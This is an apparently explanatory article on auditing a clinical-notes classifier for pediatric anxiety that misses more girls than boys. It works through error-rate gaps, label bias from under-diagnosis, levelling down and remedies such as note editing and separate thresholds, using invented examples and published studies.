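| FPR at a threshold of 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The FNR gap is 15 points, the FPRs are equal, and no amount of training would remove the gap. Even a model given each child's sex and making perfect use of the notes would miss more girls, because fewer girls' notes contain the clue.

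Pfohl and colleagues propose weighted evaluation to find out how much of a gap such differences explain. An auditor picks a characteristic that might explain the gap, weights patients so that its distribution matches that of the group in question, and recalculates the error rates. In the example with three scores, the boys could be weighted so that 30% had a score of 0.05, 50% had 0.15 and 20% had 0.60, as among the girls. The boys' FNR would then rise from 0.29 to 0.43, matching the girls' rate, so the distribution of risk explains the whole gap.

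The method also tests conditional independence, meaning whether sex still helps predict anxiety once some other information is known. If girls and boys with the same score have different chances of anxiety, the scores mean different things for the two sexes. If their chances differ when their notes are the same, a model that ignores sex is leaving out useful information.

Pfohl and colleagues checked these predictions on simulated data and on census records from California. In the census records, differences in people's characteristics explained more of the performance gaps between racial and ethnic groups when the model predicted income than when it predicted public health insurance enrollment. They did not know the true causal structure of the census data, and auditors of clinical notes will not know the structure of their data either. Pfohl and colleagues therefore want auditors to state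 their causal assumptions and use them to choose which characteristics to weight by.

Weighted evaluation cannot distinguish a gap that even the best predictor would have from one caused by poor training, which is a serious limit for a model as weak as the anxiety classifier. If a model has learned little from the kind of notes that girls tend to have, giving more weight to boys with similar notes can make the gap disappear, even though a better model might have found many of the missed girls.

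### A gap that no model could avoid

Even if the best predictor would have the same gap, more girls with anxiety go unflagged. In the example with three scores, the hospital misses 90 girls, about 28 more than it would at the boys' rate, and accurate scores don't help those girls. Corbett-Davies and Goel think it is misleading to call an algorithm unfair for identifying a real statistical pattern. They may be right about the algorithm, but that does not show that the hospital has served these girls as well as it has served the boys.

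Bernhardt and colleagues argue that an auditor who ignores the cause of a gap misses the chance to find a remedy, even if the consequences for patients could be equally bad whatever the cause. If differences in prevalence or patient mix lead to unequal error rates, developers can reweight the training data or adjust thresholds. Those methods fail if clinicians have systematically mislabeled one group, and someone then has to relabel the data.

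The two points are compatible. The FNR gap shows that the program misses affected girls more often than affected boys, and what would help depends on the cause. If girls face a stricter effective threshold, the remedy is to correct the scores or set a separate threshold for each sex. If the model was poorly trained, it needs better training. If girls' notes lack the evidence, a hospital would do better to collect it, for example with a questionnaire, than to keep adjusting the model.

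Ive and colleagues would preserve differences between groups that reflect biology, reduce those that come from how often patients visit or how clinicians write, and correct those that come from faulty diagnoses. They think symptoms and care sites both account for some of the differences between girls' and boys' notes, so the anxiety model may need more than one remedy.

### Checks for an auditor

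An auditor with access to the scores can start by recalculating FNR and FPR for each sex at every threshold. The resulting curves show how many girls and boys the classifier would find at the same FPR, without assuming bell curves. Bootstrap intervals show whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. The curves also reveal gaps that depend on the threshold. In the example with notes that mention worry, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.35 would flag every girl but no additional boys, so the classifier would still miss 30% of boys.

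A separate calibration plot for each sex shows whether one threshold sets the same standard for girls and boys. If 50% of girls with scores near 0.4 have anxiety, compared with 40% of boys, the scores are too low for girls, and a threshold of 0.5 is stricter for them than it appears.

Ive and colleagues left calibration to later work, but the 12-year-olds would be a good place to start. The model flagged 60% of the boys and 50% of the girls, although half of each sex had anxiety. Calibration plots for each sex would show whether scores ran too high for boys or too low for girls. The test set contained only about 500 girls of that age, so if the auditor divided them into ten groups by score, the observed share with anxiety in each group would be uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way. Using fewer groups would reduce that uncertainty.

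Reweighting by care site tests whether the gap comes from where patients receive care. Suppose a classifier misses 45% of children with anxiety in general pediatrics and 25% in specialist clinics, regardless of sex. If general pediatrics treats 80% of the girls with anxiety and 40% of the boys, the FNR is 0.41 for girls and 0.33 for boys. When the auditor weights the boys to match the girls' mix of clinics, their FNR also becomes 0.41. The hospital should look at the notes from general pediatrics, where the classifier misses many boys too.

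This check works only if each kind of clinic treats enough patients of both sexes. The notes in the anxiety study came from hundreds of sites, so an auditor would have to group the sites into departments. Even then, a department that treated almost no girls would provide little evidence of how the model performs for them.

The same method can test note length, but length is a less likely cause of the anxiety model's gap than it first appears. Boys' full notes were longer, but the model read at most 1,000 tokens per child, or about 730 words for either sex. The average number of words it read differed between girls and boys by no more than 15 at any age. An auditor would learn more by comparing the content of that text and the clinics it came from.

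## What if the recorded diagnoses already miss girls and women?

Every error rate so far has been calculated as if the recorded diagnoses were correct. If clinicians have overlooked some girls with anxiety, an audit counts those girls as healthy. It then scores a classifier as correct when it misses them too, and records a false positive when it identifies them. The measured FNR gap can therefore be too small or too large, and auditors can't tell which from the records alone.

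### How missing diagnoses change the error rates

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 girls have anxiety and that clinicians have diagnosed 70 of those 100. A classifier flags 60% of the diagnosed girls, 20% of the girls with undiagnosed anxiety and 10% of the girls without anxiety.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | How an audit counts them |
|---|---|---|---|
| With anxiety, diagnosed | 42 | 28 | True positives and false negatives |
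| With anxiety, undiagnosed | 6 | 24 | False positives and true negatives |
| Without anxiety | 90 | 810 | False positives and true negatives |

The audit finds an FNR of 28 / 70 = 0.40. But the classifier misses 52 of the 100 girls with anxiety, so the true FNR is 0.52. The six undiagnosed girls it correctly flags count as false positives.

If clinicians have diagnosed a share r of the patients who have the condition, the size of the error is

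**true FNR − measured FNR = (1 − r) × (share of diagnosed patients flagged − share of undiagnosed patients flagged)**

Here that is 0.30 × (0.60 − 0.20) = 0.12. The measured FNR is correct only if clinicians diagnosed everyone with the condition or the classifier finds undiagnosed patients as often as diagnosed ones. The second is unlikely for a classifier trained on clinicians' diagnoses, because it learned to recognize the kind of patient clinicians diagnose.

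Suppose that 100 of 1,000 boys also have anxiety, that clinicians have diagnosed 90 of them, and that the classifier flags the same shares as before. The boys' measured FNR is also 0.40, so equal opportunity appears to hold. But their true FNR is 0.44, which is 8 percentage points lower than the girls'.

A developer then improves the classifier so that it flags 60% of undiagnosed children too.

| | Girls, before | Boys, before | Girls, after | Boys, after |
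|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured FNR | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| True FNR | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Measured FPR | 0.103 | 0.101 | 0.116 | 0.105 |
| True FPR | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The improvement closes the true FNR gap, but the audit shows no change in FNR and an FPR gap that widens from 0.2 to 1.1 points. An auditor who required false-positive parity would prefer the worse classifier. The distortion is small here because only 3% of the girls without a diagnosis have anxiety. It would be larger in a psychiatric clinic, where that percentage would be higher.

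Recorded prevalence is also wrong, at 7% for girls and 9% for boys when the true figure is 10% for both. *Conceptualizing bias in EHR data*, a study of a childhood obesity classifier, warns that under-diagnosis can misrepresent how common a condition is in vulnerable groups. An auditor who uses recorded prevalence to weigh missed cases against false alarms would underestimate the harm to girls.

### Training on the same records

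Faulty records also affect what a classifier learns. Suppose half of the girls and half of the boys with a certain kind of note have anxiety, and clinicians diagnose 70% of the girls who have it and 90% of the boys who have it. A model that knows each child's sex and fits the records perfectly will score these girls at 0.35 and these boys at 0.45. At a threshold of 0.4, it flags all of the boys and none of the girls, including the girls whom clinicians did diagnose. A calibration plot based on the same records would look perfect for both sexes.

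*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) tested this kind of error by relabeling some of the disadvantaged group's positive cases as negative in the training data. This affected fairness considerably more than reducing the group's share of the data did, and it significantly changed the group's true-positive rate. Adding more notes about girls may therefore do little to improve fairness if the same diagnoses are missing from them.

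When the test labels are faulty too, an audit can show the gap between groups shrinking when it is actually growing. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) shows this with programs that outline objects in pictures. As the label corruption level in a set of face photographs rose from 50% to 75%, the measured gap fell from 11.4 to 10.0 points, but the true gap rose from 5.5 to 17.0. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) calls this the "biased ruler" effect.

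### Do clinicians miss girls more often?

The invented example assumes that they do. The evidence is indirect, and some of it points the other way.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues cite research on adults in which clinicians under-diagnosed women, including women with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Ive and colleagues, however, mention that female patients are over-diagnosed with depression because of misperceptions. Among children, *Detecting Pediatric Emergency Service Use for Suicide and Self-Harm* found that diagnosis codes and stated reasons for visits were less accurate for boys than for girls, so an audit that used such codes as labels could misjudge boys more. To find out whether clinicians miss anxiety more often in girls or in boys, researchers would have to assess both, including children without a diagnosis.

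There is better evidence that clinicians write different things about different patients. In *Race and gender disparities in mental health documentation in primary care* (Fairfax and Wilder, 2026), 111 American healthcare providers watched videos of patients who differed in race and gender and then wrote clinical notes. They documented fewer mental health concerns for Black patients and recommended less follow-up care. The differences by sex concerned substance use. Notes on men contained more questions about drugs and more justifying language about alcohol. Because this was an experiment, the differences are hard to attribute to the patients' health. But the experiment gives little support to the idea that clinicians record fewer mental health concerns for women.

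*Gender and ethnicity bias in medicine*, an analysis of 1.8 million critical care records, found that physicians wrote more about emotion, both positive and negative, when the patient was a woman. The analysis adjusted for diagnosis and each physician's usual style. More emotional language could make anxiety easier for a classifier to detect in women, or make women with and without anxiety harder to tell apart.

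In other settings the differences are slight. Kuipers, Overmars and colleagues (2026), in *Sex differences in documented clinical features of memory clinic patients*, used software to extract symptoms and other features from 1,036 letters about patients at a Dutch memory clinic. Stress appeared in 6.2% of women's letters and 2.3% of men's, and headache in 11.7% and 8.1%. None of the differences was statistically significant after correction for testing 25 features. But seven were significant before correction, and chance alone would produce about one, so some of the small differences are probably real. Women's letters were also more likely to state that the patient did not have headaches. This suggests that clinicians asked women about headaches more often, and a symptom can be missing from a record because nobody asked about it.

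### Undiagnosed children in the anxiety study

The controls in the pediatric anxiety study were children who had no anxiety code when the matched child received a diagnosis. Some may have had unrecognized anxiety, and some may have received a diagnosis soon afterward. Ive and colleagues list label bias as one of four sources of unfair predictions, but they study another, differences in wording.

Undiagnosed anxiety among the controls would barely change the study's false-positive rates. Even if clinicians missed half of the roughly 8% of American children who have an anxiety disorder, only about 4% of the controls would have anxiety, and correcting their labels would change the girls' average false-positive rate by less than one percentage point.

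The effect on FNR could be much larger, because undiagnosed children would then make up half of all children with anxiety. The table below assumes the classifier flags undiagnosed children no more often than it flagged the controls (36% of girls and 37% of boys).

| Share of children with anxiety whom clinicians miss | Girls' true FNR | Boys' true FNR | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
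| 30% of girls, 10% of boys | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| 30% of both | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.07 |
| 10% of girls, 30% of boys | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.03 |

The gap stays positive in every row. For it to disappear, clinicians would have to miss about a third of the boys with anxiety and none of the girls.

Over-diagnosis of girls could also create an FNR gap, because the audit would count a girl wrongly diagnosed with anxiety as missed if the classifier correctly left her unflagged. But if the classifier treated such girls like the controls, about a third of the diagnosed girls and none of the diagnosed boys would have to be free of anxiety to produce the whole 9-point gap. Faulty diagnoses could change the size of the study's gap considerably, but they are unlikely to explain all of it.

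### The dispute over chest X-rays

The most thorough argument about faulty labels concerns the X-ray audit by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, which used 707,626 images from hospitals in Boston, Stanford and Bethesda. In the Boston data, sick patients were more likely to get a "no finding" result if they were female, under 20, Black, Hispanic or insured through Medicaid, the US program for people with low incomes. In the Bethesda data, disease was missed more often in men than in women.

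The labels came from software that extracted diagnoses from radiologists' reports. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are "not an unbiased ground truth", since clinicians may already under-diagnose the same groups. They worry that programs amplify the problem by missing both the patients clinicians miss and some whom clinicians diagnosed.

Bernhardt and colleagues replied that such data cannot show that a program learned under-diagnosis from its training labels. The original team had split the images at random, so any bias in the training labels was also in the test labels. A program that had learned to miss the same women as the radiologists would agree with the test labels, and an audit might find no gap. A fair program would detect disease in some women labelled healthy, and an audit would count those results as false positives. An auditor can blame the program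 for a gap only by assuming that the test labels are largely correct. But the training labels would then be largely correct too, and the program could not have learned under-diagnosis from them.

The first part of this objection is right, as the invented example shows, but the dilemma at the end is less convincing. Labels can be correct for the patients clinicians diagnosed and wrong for those they missed, and a program trained on them can still learn to give women lower scores. It will then miss some of the diagnosed women, and an audit can detect those misses. A fair program tested on such labels also would not produce the pattern in the X-ray audit, because it would appear to raise more false alarms in under-diagnosed groups, and the audit found fewer.

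That leaves other explanations, such as the differences in age and disease prevalence discussed earlier. Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) made a similar point in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues published a formal reply, and two of them also helped check the labels directly. For *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022), a radiologist read 1,200 reports that the software had labeled "no finding" and found the label correct in only 64.1% of them. Accuracy did not differ significantly by sex or ethnicity, but it was worst for patients over 80.

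This is somewhat reassuring about the sex gap, although with about 600 reports per sex, the check could have missed a difference of 5 points. The check also has two larger limits. The reviewing radiologist did not read reports that the software had labeled as showing disease, which are needed to calculate the rate of missed disease. The reviewer also read only the text, so the check could not reveal disease that the original radiologist had overlooked. As Zhang and colleagues say, better software would fix errors in extracting diagnoses from reports but not biases in how radiologists write them.

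*Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2023) found that programs detected collapsed lungs better in men in the Bethesda data and better in women in the Stanford data. When the researchers trained programs on one dataset and tested them on the other, the gap between the sexes was large only in tests on the Bethesda images, whichever dataset was used for training. The gap may therefore come from the test data's labels, patients or image quality, but the researchers could not determine which. Cropping women's breasts out of the images, in case they obscured the lungs, did not remove the gap.

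*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a program that had learned from X-rays and their reports without any diagnostic labels. On 666 Stanford images, the program was about as accurate as three radiologists, but its gaps in missed disease by sex, age and race were larger than theirs. Other radiologists had labeled the images, so software misreading reports cannot explain this result.

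The comparison favors the radiologists, however. If radiologists tend to overlook the same signs in women, the reference labels will miss them too, and the three readers will seem more even-handed than they are. The statistics also overstate how certain the results are. Yang and colleagues report a p-value of about 10⁻¹³¹ for one of the sex differences, which 666 images could not support. They presumably compared bootstrap draws as if each were new data. In another dataset, they report a sex gap of 24 points for a finding that appeared in only 102 images, with a 95% interval 3.5 points wide. If half of those images were of women, the interval should be at least 22 points wide. The study is good evidence that sex gaps can exist without automatic labels, but weak evidence of how large they are.

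### Ways to get better labels

The most direct remedy is for clinicians to review a sample of charts and make their own diagnoses without seeing the diagnosis codes or the classifier's predictions. They should work from charts with names and pronouns removed, so that the patient's sex has less influence on their diagnoses.

Reviewers must read a random sample of the unflagged charts as well as the flagged ones. In the invented example, 96 girls without a diagnosis are flagged and 834 are not. If reviewers read only the 96 flagged charts, they would find the six undiagnosed girls with anxiety among them and revise the FNR to 28 / 76 = 0.37, further from the true 0.52 than before. A random quarter of the unflagged charts, about 208, would include about six more girls with anxiety, each counted as four. The corrected FNR would be about right on average, but with so few cases it could easily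 fall anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6.

Chart review is slow. Gao and Gronsbell (2025), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, note that labeling one discharge summary can take up to ten minutes and often involves several clinicians. At ten minutes per chart, one reviewer would need about 50 hours for the 304 girls' charts. A reviewer can also find only what someone wrote down, so if clinicians never asked a girl about worry, the reviewer will probably miss her anxiety too.

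Structured interviews, in which a trained interviewer asks every child the same diagnostic questions, avoid that problem. They are the better reference standard for undiagnosed anxiety, but expensive. Detecting a 9-point gap requires 460 girls and 460 boys with anxiety, so if 10% of children have it, researchers would have to interview about 9,200. The interviews would also have to take place close to when the notes were written, so they can't be used for old records. Interview results can still mislead, because children, parents and teachers often describe the same symptoms differently, and families who agree to take part may not be typical.

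A cheaper check is to follow the controls for the next few years. If those the classifier flagged are much more likely than the others to receive an anxiety diagnosis, some of its apparent false alarms were early detections. This check finds only children whom clinicians eventually diagnose, so it could still miss more girls than boys.

Later outcomes can also introduce their own biases. Gao and Gronsbell describe a commercial program that used the cost of patients' care to predict how much care they needed. Black patients had lower costs than equally sick white patients because they had less access to care, so the program selected too few of them for extra help.

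Statistical methods can make a small set of expert labels go further. Gao and Gronsbell start with a random sample that experts have labeled and a much larger set of unlabeled records. Within each group, they fit a model that estimates the probability of the condition from the classifier's score, its decision and other facts about the patient. They then apply it to the unlabeled records and calculate

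**sensitivity = sum of the probabilities for flagged patients / sum of the probabilities for all patients**

They tested the method on a classifier that detects depression from Boston discharge summaries, using 872 expert labels and 28,766 unlabeled patients. It reduced the variance of the estimated gaps between white and other patients by at least 43.5% compared with using the expert labels alone. They did not compare the sexes. An audit for sex bias could include diagnosis codes among the inputs to the model that estimates the probability of anxiety, so that a missing code would lower the estimate without setting it to zero.

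The method needs a random sample of patients, either overall or within each group. Stronger assumptions can make the estimates less reliable. In one simulation, an older method that assumed a particular shape for the scores produced 95% intervals that contained the true gap only about 70% of the time. With more labels, the figure fell below 40%, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong answer. Even the better method can only reproduce the experts' judgment, so if the experts under-diagnose girls, its estimates will have the same bias.

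## Does closing the gap help the patients who were missed?

A developer can close an FNR gap without finding any more girls. In the invented example, the classifier misses 84 of 200 girls with anxiety (42%) and 36 of 120 boys (30%). Raising the boys' threshold until the classifier missed 50 of them would make the FNR 42% for both sexes. Lowering the girls' threshold until it missed only 60 of them would make it 30% for both. Either change closes the 12-point gap, but only the second finds more girls with anxiety, 24 of them.

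In the pediatric anxiety study, Ive and colleagues report that editing the training notes narrowed the average gap by 27%, but the edits did not make the models noticeably more accurate for girls. At two of the five ages, the new models missed more girls than the old ones. Lowering the threshold is a more dependable way to find missed girls, although it also causes more false alarms.

### Levelling down

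Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, use the term "levelling down" for closing a gap by making the better-served group worse off. They imagine a program that predicts lung cancer and underestimates the risk of Black patients. Its developers first flag additional Black patients, choosing those about whom the program is least confident. This catches more cancers but also raises more false alarms, so the developers stop when further flags would reduce accuracy too much. If a gap remains, they can close it by removing flags from white patients, which leaves more white patients with undiagnosed cancer and doesn't help any Black patients.

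Fairness software tends to raise one group's sensitivity and lower the other's, because equal opportunity requires the two rates to match but doesn't set their level. The software usually looks for the matching rates that preserve the most accuracy, and changing doubtful decisions in both groups reduces accuracy least. When Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular toolkits, each reached parity partly by improving results for the worse-off sex and partly by worsening them for the other. They also cite tests of image-recognition programs in which most fairness methods lowered average sensitivity in every group.

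In the invented example, closing the FNR gap could more than double the number of girls missed. Suppose that the scores of girls with and without anxiety form two bell curves of equal width, 0.73 standard deviations apart, and that the boys' curves are 1.05 apart. These distances reproduce the example's error rates. The most accurate pair of thresholds that satisfies equal opportunity would miss 93% of both the girls and the boys with anxiety. Accuracy would rise from 69% to 84% and the FNR gap would be zero, but the classifier would miss 186 girls instead of 84.

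Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down is sometimes justified. A college that has always spent far more on men's sport may have to cut that budget to fund women's teams. Officials in Benton County, Oregon, suspended all marriage licenses during a dispute over same-sex marriage, as a temporary step toward extending the right to everyone. They argue that neither case resembles cancer screening, because finding a man's cancer does not make it harder to find a woman's. This is true of the prediction, but the specialist appointments that follow it may be scarce.

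One proposal replaces equal rates with minimum rates. A hospital might require the classifier to find at least 70% of the children with anxiety of each sex. The developer would then have to lower the threshold for girls and would gain nothing by missing more boys. However, a classifier that found 70% of the girls with anxiety and 95% of the boys would still meet the requirement, so an auditor would still have to report the gap.

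### Editing the training notes

Ive and colleagues tried two ways of editing the notes. The first aimed to even out how much information girls' and boys' notes contained. The team gave each word a TF-IDF score, which is how often the word occurs in one child's notes multiplied by a measure of how rare it is across all children's notes. In a common version of the formula, a word that occurs three times in a child's notes and is found in the notes of one child in 100 scores 3 × ln(100) = 13.8, while a word found in every child's notes scores zero. The team then averaged the scores in each sentence and deleted the 20% of sentences with the lowest averages.

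The second method hid the child's sex. Software found names, grouped variant spellings such as "Jonathan" and "Johnathan", and replaced them with "person1", "person2" and so on. It also replaced "she" and "he" with "they". The team trained new models on notes edited by each method and by both together. As a control, it trained others on notes with 20% of sentences deleted at random. It tested every model on the unedited test notes.

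TF-IDF measures a word's rarity rather than its relevance to anxiety, and the team's own example of a high-scoring word is "myopia". The 1,000-token limit had already made the text the models read nearly the same length for both sexes, so the filter probably did little to equalize length. It mainly changed which sentences fitted within that limit.

The table shows the preprint's error rates before and after sentence filtering.

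| Age | Girls' FNR | Boys' FNR | FNR gap | Girls' FPR | Boys' FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.37 → 0.36 | 0.24 → 0.34 | 0.13 → 0.02 | 0.52 → 0.49 | 0.61 → 0.55 |
| 8 | 0.62 → 0.42 | 0.58 → 0.42 | 0.04 → 0 | 0.17 → 0.35 | 0.14 → 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.36 → 0.41 | 0.28 → 0.27 | 0.08 → 0.14 | 0.51 → 0.43 | 0.37 → 0.41 |
| 12 | 0.36 → 0.48 | 0.28 → 0.39 | 0.08 → 0.09 | 0.36 → 0.26 | 0.48 → 0.37 |
| 15 | 0.55 → 0.43 | 0.42 → 0.36 | 0.13 → 0.07 | 0.24 → 0.35 | 0.26 → 0.44 |
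| Mean | 0.45 → 0.42 | 0.36 → 0.36 | 0.09 → 0.06 | 0.36 → 0.38 | 0.37 → 0.44 |

The gap shrank most at age 5, almost entirely because the boys' FNR rose by 10 points. The girls' FNR fell by 1 point.

At ages 8 and 15, the new models missed far fewer girls, but they also flagged many more children without anxiety. At age 15, the girls' FNR fell by 12 points while their FPR rose by 11. The original model could have done about as well with a lower threshold and no editing or retraining. If its scores formed bell curves, lowering the girls' threshold until their FPR reached 0.35 would have brought their FNR down to about 0.42.

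The new models missed 5 more of every 100 girls with anxiety at age 10, and 12 more at age 12. The false-negative gap at age 10 widened from 8 to 14 percentage points. But the balanced-error ratio at that age fell from 1.33 to 1.24, mainly because the girls' false-positive rate dropped. This put the ratio just inside the limit of 1.25, so an auditor who relied on it would have recorded a success.

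On average, the girls' FNR fell by 3 points, while the boys' hardly changed. The results look less favorable when measured by accuracy, which weights the false-negative and false-positive rates equally in these matched samples.

| Training notes | Girls' FNR | Boys' FNR | FNR gap | Girls' accuracy | Boys' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Random sentences deleted | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
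| Low-scoring sentences deleted | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Names and pronouns replaced | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Both methods | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The models' accuracy for girls was 0.60 with every version of the notes. Sentence filtering eliminated the accuracy gap because the models became less accurate for boys. Cincinnati Children's says that the edits maintained overall accuracy. That is roughly true in the preprint, where filtering lowered accuracy for all children together by only 1 point, but nearly all of the loss was among boys.

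Using both methods narrowed the average gap by about 2 points, but the resulting models missed more girls and more boys than the original models did. At age 10, the combination moved the BER ratio from 1.33 to 0.98, close to parity, while the FNR for girls rose from 0.36 to 0.58.

The edits also made the models more confident. The share of predictions between 0.4 and 0.6 fell from 27% to 18% with sentence filtering and to 15% with both methods. The team counts this as an improvement but did not test calibration, and a model that becomes more confident without becoming more accurate may be overconfident.

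Even the 27% reduction is uncertain. The rounded rates in the table give a reduction of 2.8 points, or 30%, but the change at individual ages ranged from −11 to +6 points. That spread gives a 95% interval of −11 to +5 points for the average change, so filtering may have had no effect on the gap. Retraining a model on slightly different text can also shift its error rates considerably. At age 12, the random deletions raised the girls' FNR from 0.36 to 0.53 and the boys' from 0.28 to 0.44. Training each method several times would show which of these changes were due to the editing.

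The preprint also reports that the combined method narrowed the racial gap in FNR by 3.4 points. That holds only if one ignores which group the model missed more often. With the sign of each gap kept, the average gap was about 5 points before the edits and 6 points after.

### Removing gendered words

Replacing names and pronouns alone did not narrow the gap between the sexes, and the resulting models missed 54% of girls with anxiety, up from 45%. One possible reason is that the models trained on notes that said "they" but then had to classify notes that said "she" and "he". A more basic reason is that matching cases and controls had already made sex uninformative, so there was little bias of this kind to remove.

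Hiding a patient's sex is also harder than it seems. Before the anxiety study, Minot, Cheney and colleagues (2021) tried it on two collections of clinical notes, in *Interpretable bias mitigation for textual data*. They ranked words by how much their use differed between women's and men's notes, deleted the most gendered ones, and trained one program to guess the patient's sex and others to recognize common conditions. They scored these programs from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect).

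In notes from intensive care patients, deleting the 268 most gendered words cut a classifier's score for predicting patients' sex from above 0.9 to about 0.2. Most classifiers for medical conditions lost little performance, even after much heavier deletion. The exception was urinary tract infection, which is more common in women. The heaviest deletions removed all predictive power for that condition. Some gendered words are also medical evidence, and Minot and colleagues suggest that anatomical differences may explain the loss.

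In the other collection, the researchers deleted only 20 obvious words, such as pronouns. After one pass through the training data, a program could not guess the patient's sex. After ten passes, its score had recovered to 0.88, from 0.94 before the deletions, because it had learned to infer sex from the remaining text. A version built for clinical language recovered to 0.56. Hardt and colleagues note more generally that leaving out a protected characteristic is ineffective when other information reveals it.

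Adding information may help more than removing it. In the study of children's emergency visits described earlier, Edgcomb (2026) added notes to the other data. The differences in AUC between groups shrank because results improved for the worse-off groups, which looks like levelling up.

### A separate threshold for each sex

Hardt and colleagues proposed keeping the trained model and changing only how its scores are used, a method known as post-processing. A developer takes a sample of patients whose sex and true condition are recorded and calculates sensitivity at every threshold for each sex. The developer then picks one threshold for girls and another for boys that give the same sensitivity. Many such pairs exist, so the method selects the one with the lowest weighted total of false negatives and false positives, using weights the developer sets. To classify a new patient, the program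 needs only the score and the patient's sex.

The next table shows how the invented classifier could perform if the threshold were lowered only for girls. It assumes the bell curves described above, which are 0.73 standard deviations apart.

| Girls' FNR | Girls missed, of 200 | Girls' FPR | Girls wrongly flagged, of 800 | Extra false alarms per extra girl found, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
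| 0.42 (now) | 84 | 0.30 | 240 | – |
| 0.36 | 72 | 0.36 | 285 | 3.8 |
| 0.30 | 60 | 0.42 | 336 | 4.3 |
| 0.20 | 40 | 0.55 | 437 | 5.1 |
| 0.10 | 20 | 0.71 | 569 | 6.6 |

Lowering the girls' threshold to match the boys' FNR of 0.30 would find 24 more girls and wrongly flag 96 others, or four false alarms for each girl found. Flagging girls at random, as in the earlier example, would produce 160 false alarms to find as many. The change is worthwhile if missing a girl is more than about four times as bad as a false alarm. If it is nine times as bad, the hospital should lower the threshold well below the level that closes the gap.

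In this example, a single threshold already holds girls and boys with the same risk to different standards, which is what some critics of equal error rates object to in separate thresholds. Under the bell-curve assumption, a girl whose score is at the current threshold has a 22% chance of having anxiety, while a boy with the same score has a 12% chance. Lowering the girls' threshold until the FNRs match reduces the 22% to 18%, which brings the two standards closer. In the earlier example with three calibrated scores, equalizing the FNRs moved the standards apart. A developer should therefore check what the scores mean for each sex before changing either threshold.

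Setting separate thresholds by sex raises legal doubts. Mittelstadt and colleagues note that laws against direct discrimination forbid treating people less favorably because of a protected characteristic such as sex. A boy may miss out on an interview that a girl with the same score would get. The hospital could reply that the score indicates a lower risk for him, but it would need good evidence, and a court might not accept the argument.

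The program also needs a recorded sex for every patient, and someone has to decide which threshold applies when the record is blank or wrong. The thresholds also depend on the sample used to choose them. If it contains 200 girls with anxiety, a threshold with a measured FNR of 0.30 could have a true FNR of about 0.24 to 0.36, and a change in the patients or the notes could shift the rate further.

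A hospital that wants to avoid these problems could lower the threshold for everyone. If it lowered both sexes' threshold by the amount needed to bring the girls' FNR to 0.30, the boys' FNR would fall to about 0.20. The classifier would find the same 24 additional girls, plus 12 additional boys, but it would add about 202 false alarms instead of 96. The 106 extra false alarms would all be for boys without anxiety. The FNR gap would still be about 10 points, but the girls whom the classifier used to miss would benefit exactly as much as if the gap had been closed.

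### Testing thresholds against recalibration

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, compared separate thresholds with another form of post-processing. Their audit framework covers everything from measuring gaps to monitoring a program after release. They tested it on synthetic patients, 12,000 for each of 16 diseases, so that they could build in a disparity and know its cause. The records contained clinical measurements instead of notes, and the groups in this comparison differed in health insurance, not sex.

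The alternative was Platt scaling, which fits a simple curve for each group to turn its scores into better-calibrated probabilities. The researchers judged both methods by the equalized-odds difference, which is the larger of the gaps in sensitivity and FPR. They ran three random cohorts for each disease, for a total of 48 runs. They also required that the separate thresholds preserve at least 96% of the original accuracy.

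| | Original | Platt scaling | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average equalized-odds difference | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Runs in which it shrank | – | 19 of 48 | 48 of 48 |

Platt scaling made the probabilities more accurate in 33 of the 48 runs, but it widened the error-rate gap in 28. It keeps the order of patients within each group, so with a single cutoff it can only change where that cutoff falls in each group's ranking. Better calibration brings the groups closer to a common standard of risk, but a common standard can still produce unequal error rates, as the example with three scores showed.

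Roy and colleagues report several measures side by side. A single combined score would have hidden that one method improved calibration but did not reliably improve error rates. But their results for separate thresholds give only the size of the gap before and after, so a reader cannot tell whether the program missed fewer patients in the worse-off group or more in the others. The results also do not show that separate thresholds would work for a sex gap, because the researchers built no disparity by sex into the data.

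They think which measure takes priority should depend on what the program is for. They favor equal FNRs for predicting which patients will soon return to hospital, since a false alarm mostly wastes resources. They favor calibration for estimates of the risk of death, which doctors use as probabilities in discussions with families. For alerts about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, they favor equal FNRs at a fixed alarm rate, because a missed case can be fatal within hours but staff who receive too many alarms start to ignore them.

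A fixed alarm rate can also justify some levelling down. The invented classifier flags 704 children. If the clinic cannot handle more, the developer can lower the girls' threshold only by raising the boys'. Under the bell-curve assumption, the FNRs would meet at about 0.36. The classifier would find 12 more girls and miss seven more boys, a net gain of five children with about the same number of flags. Mittelstadt and colleagues tolerate a loss to one group only when another group's gain depends on it, as it does here. A clinic with room for more interviews could find the 12 girls without missing the seven boys.
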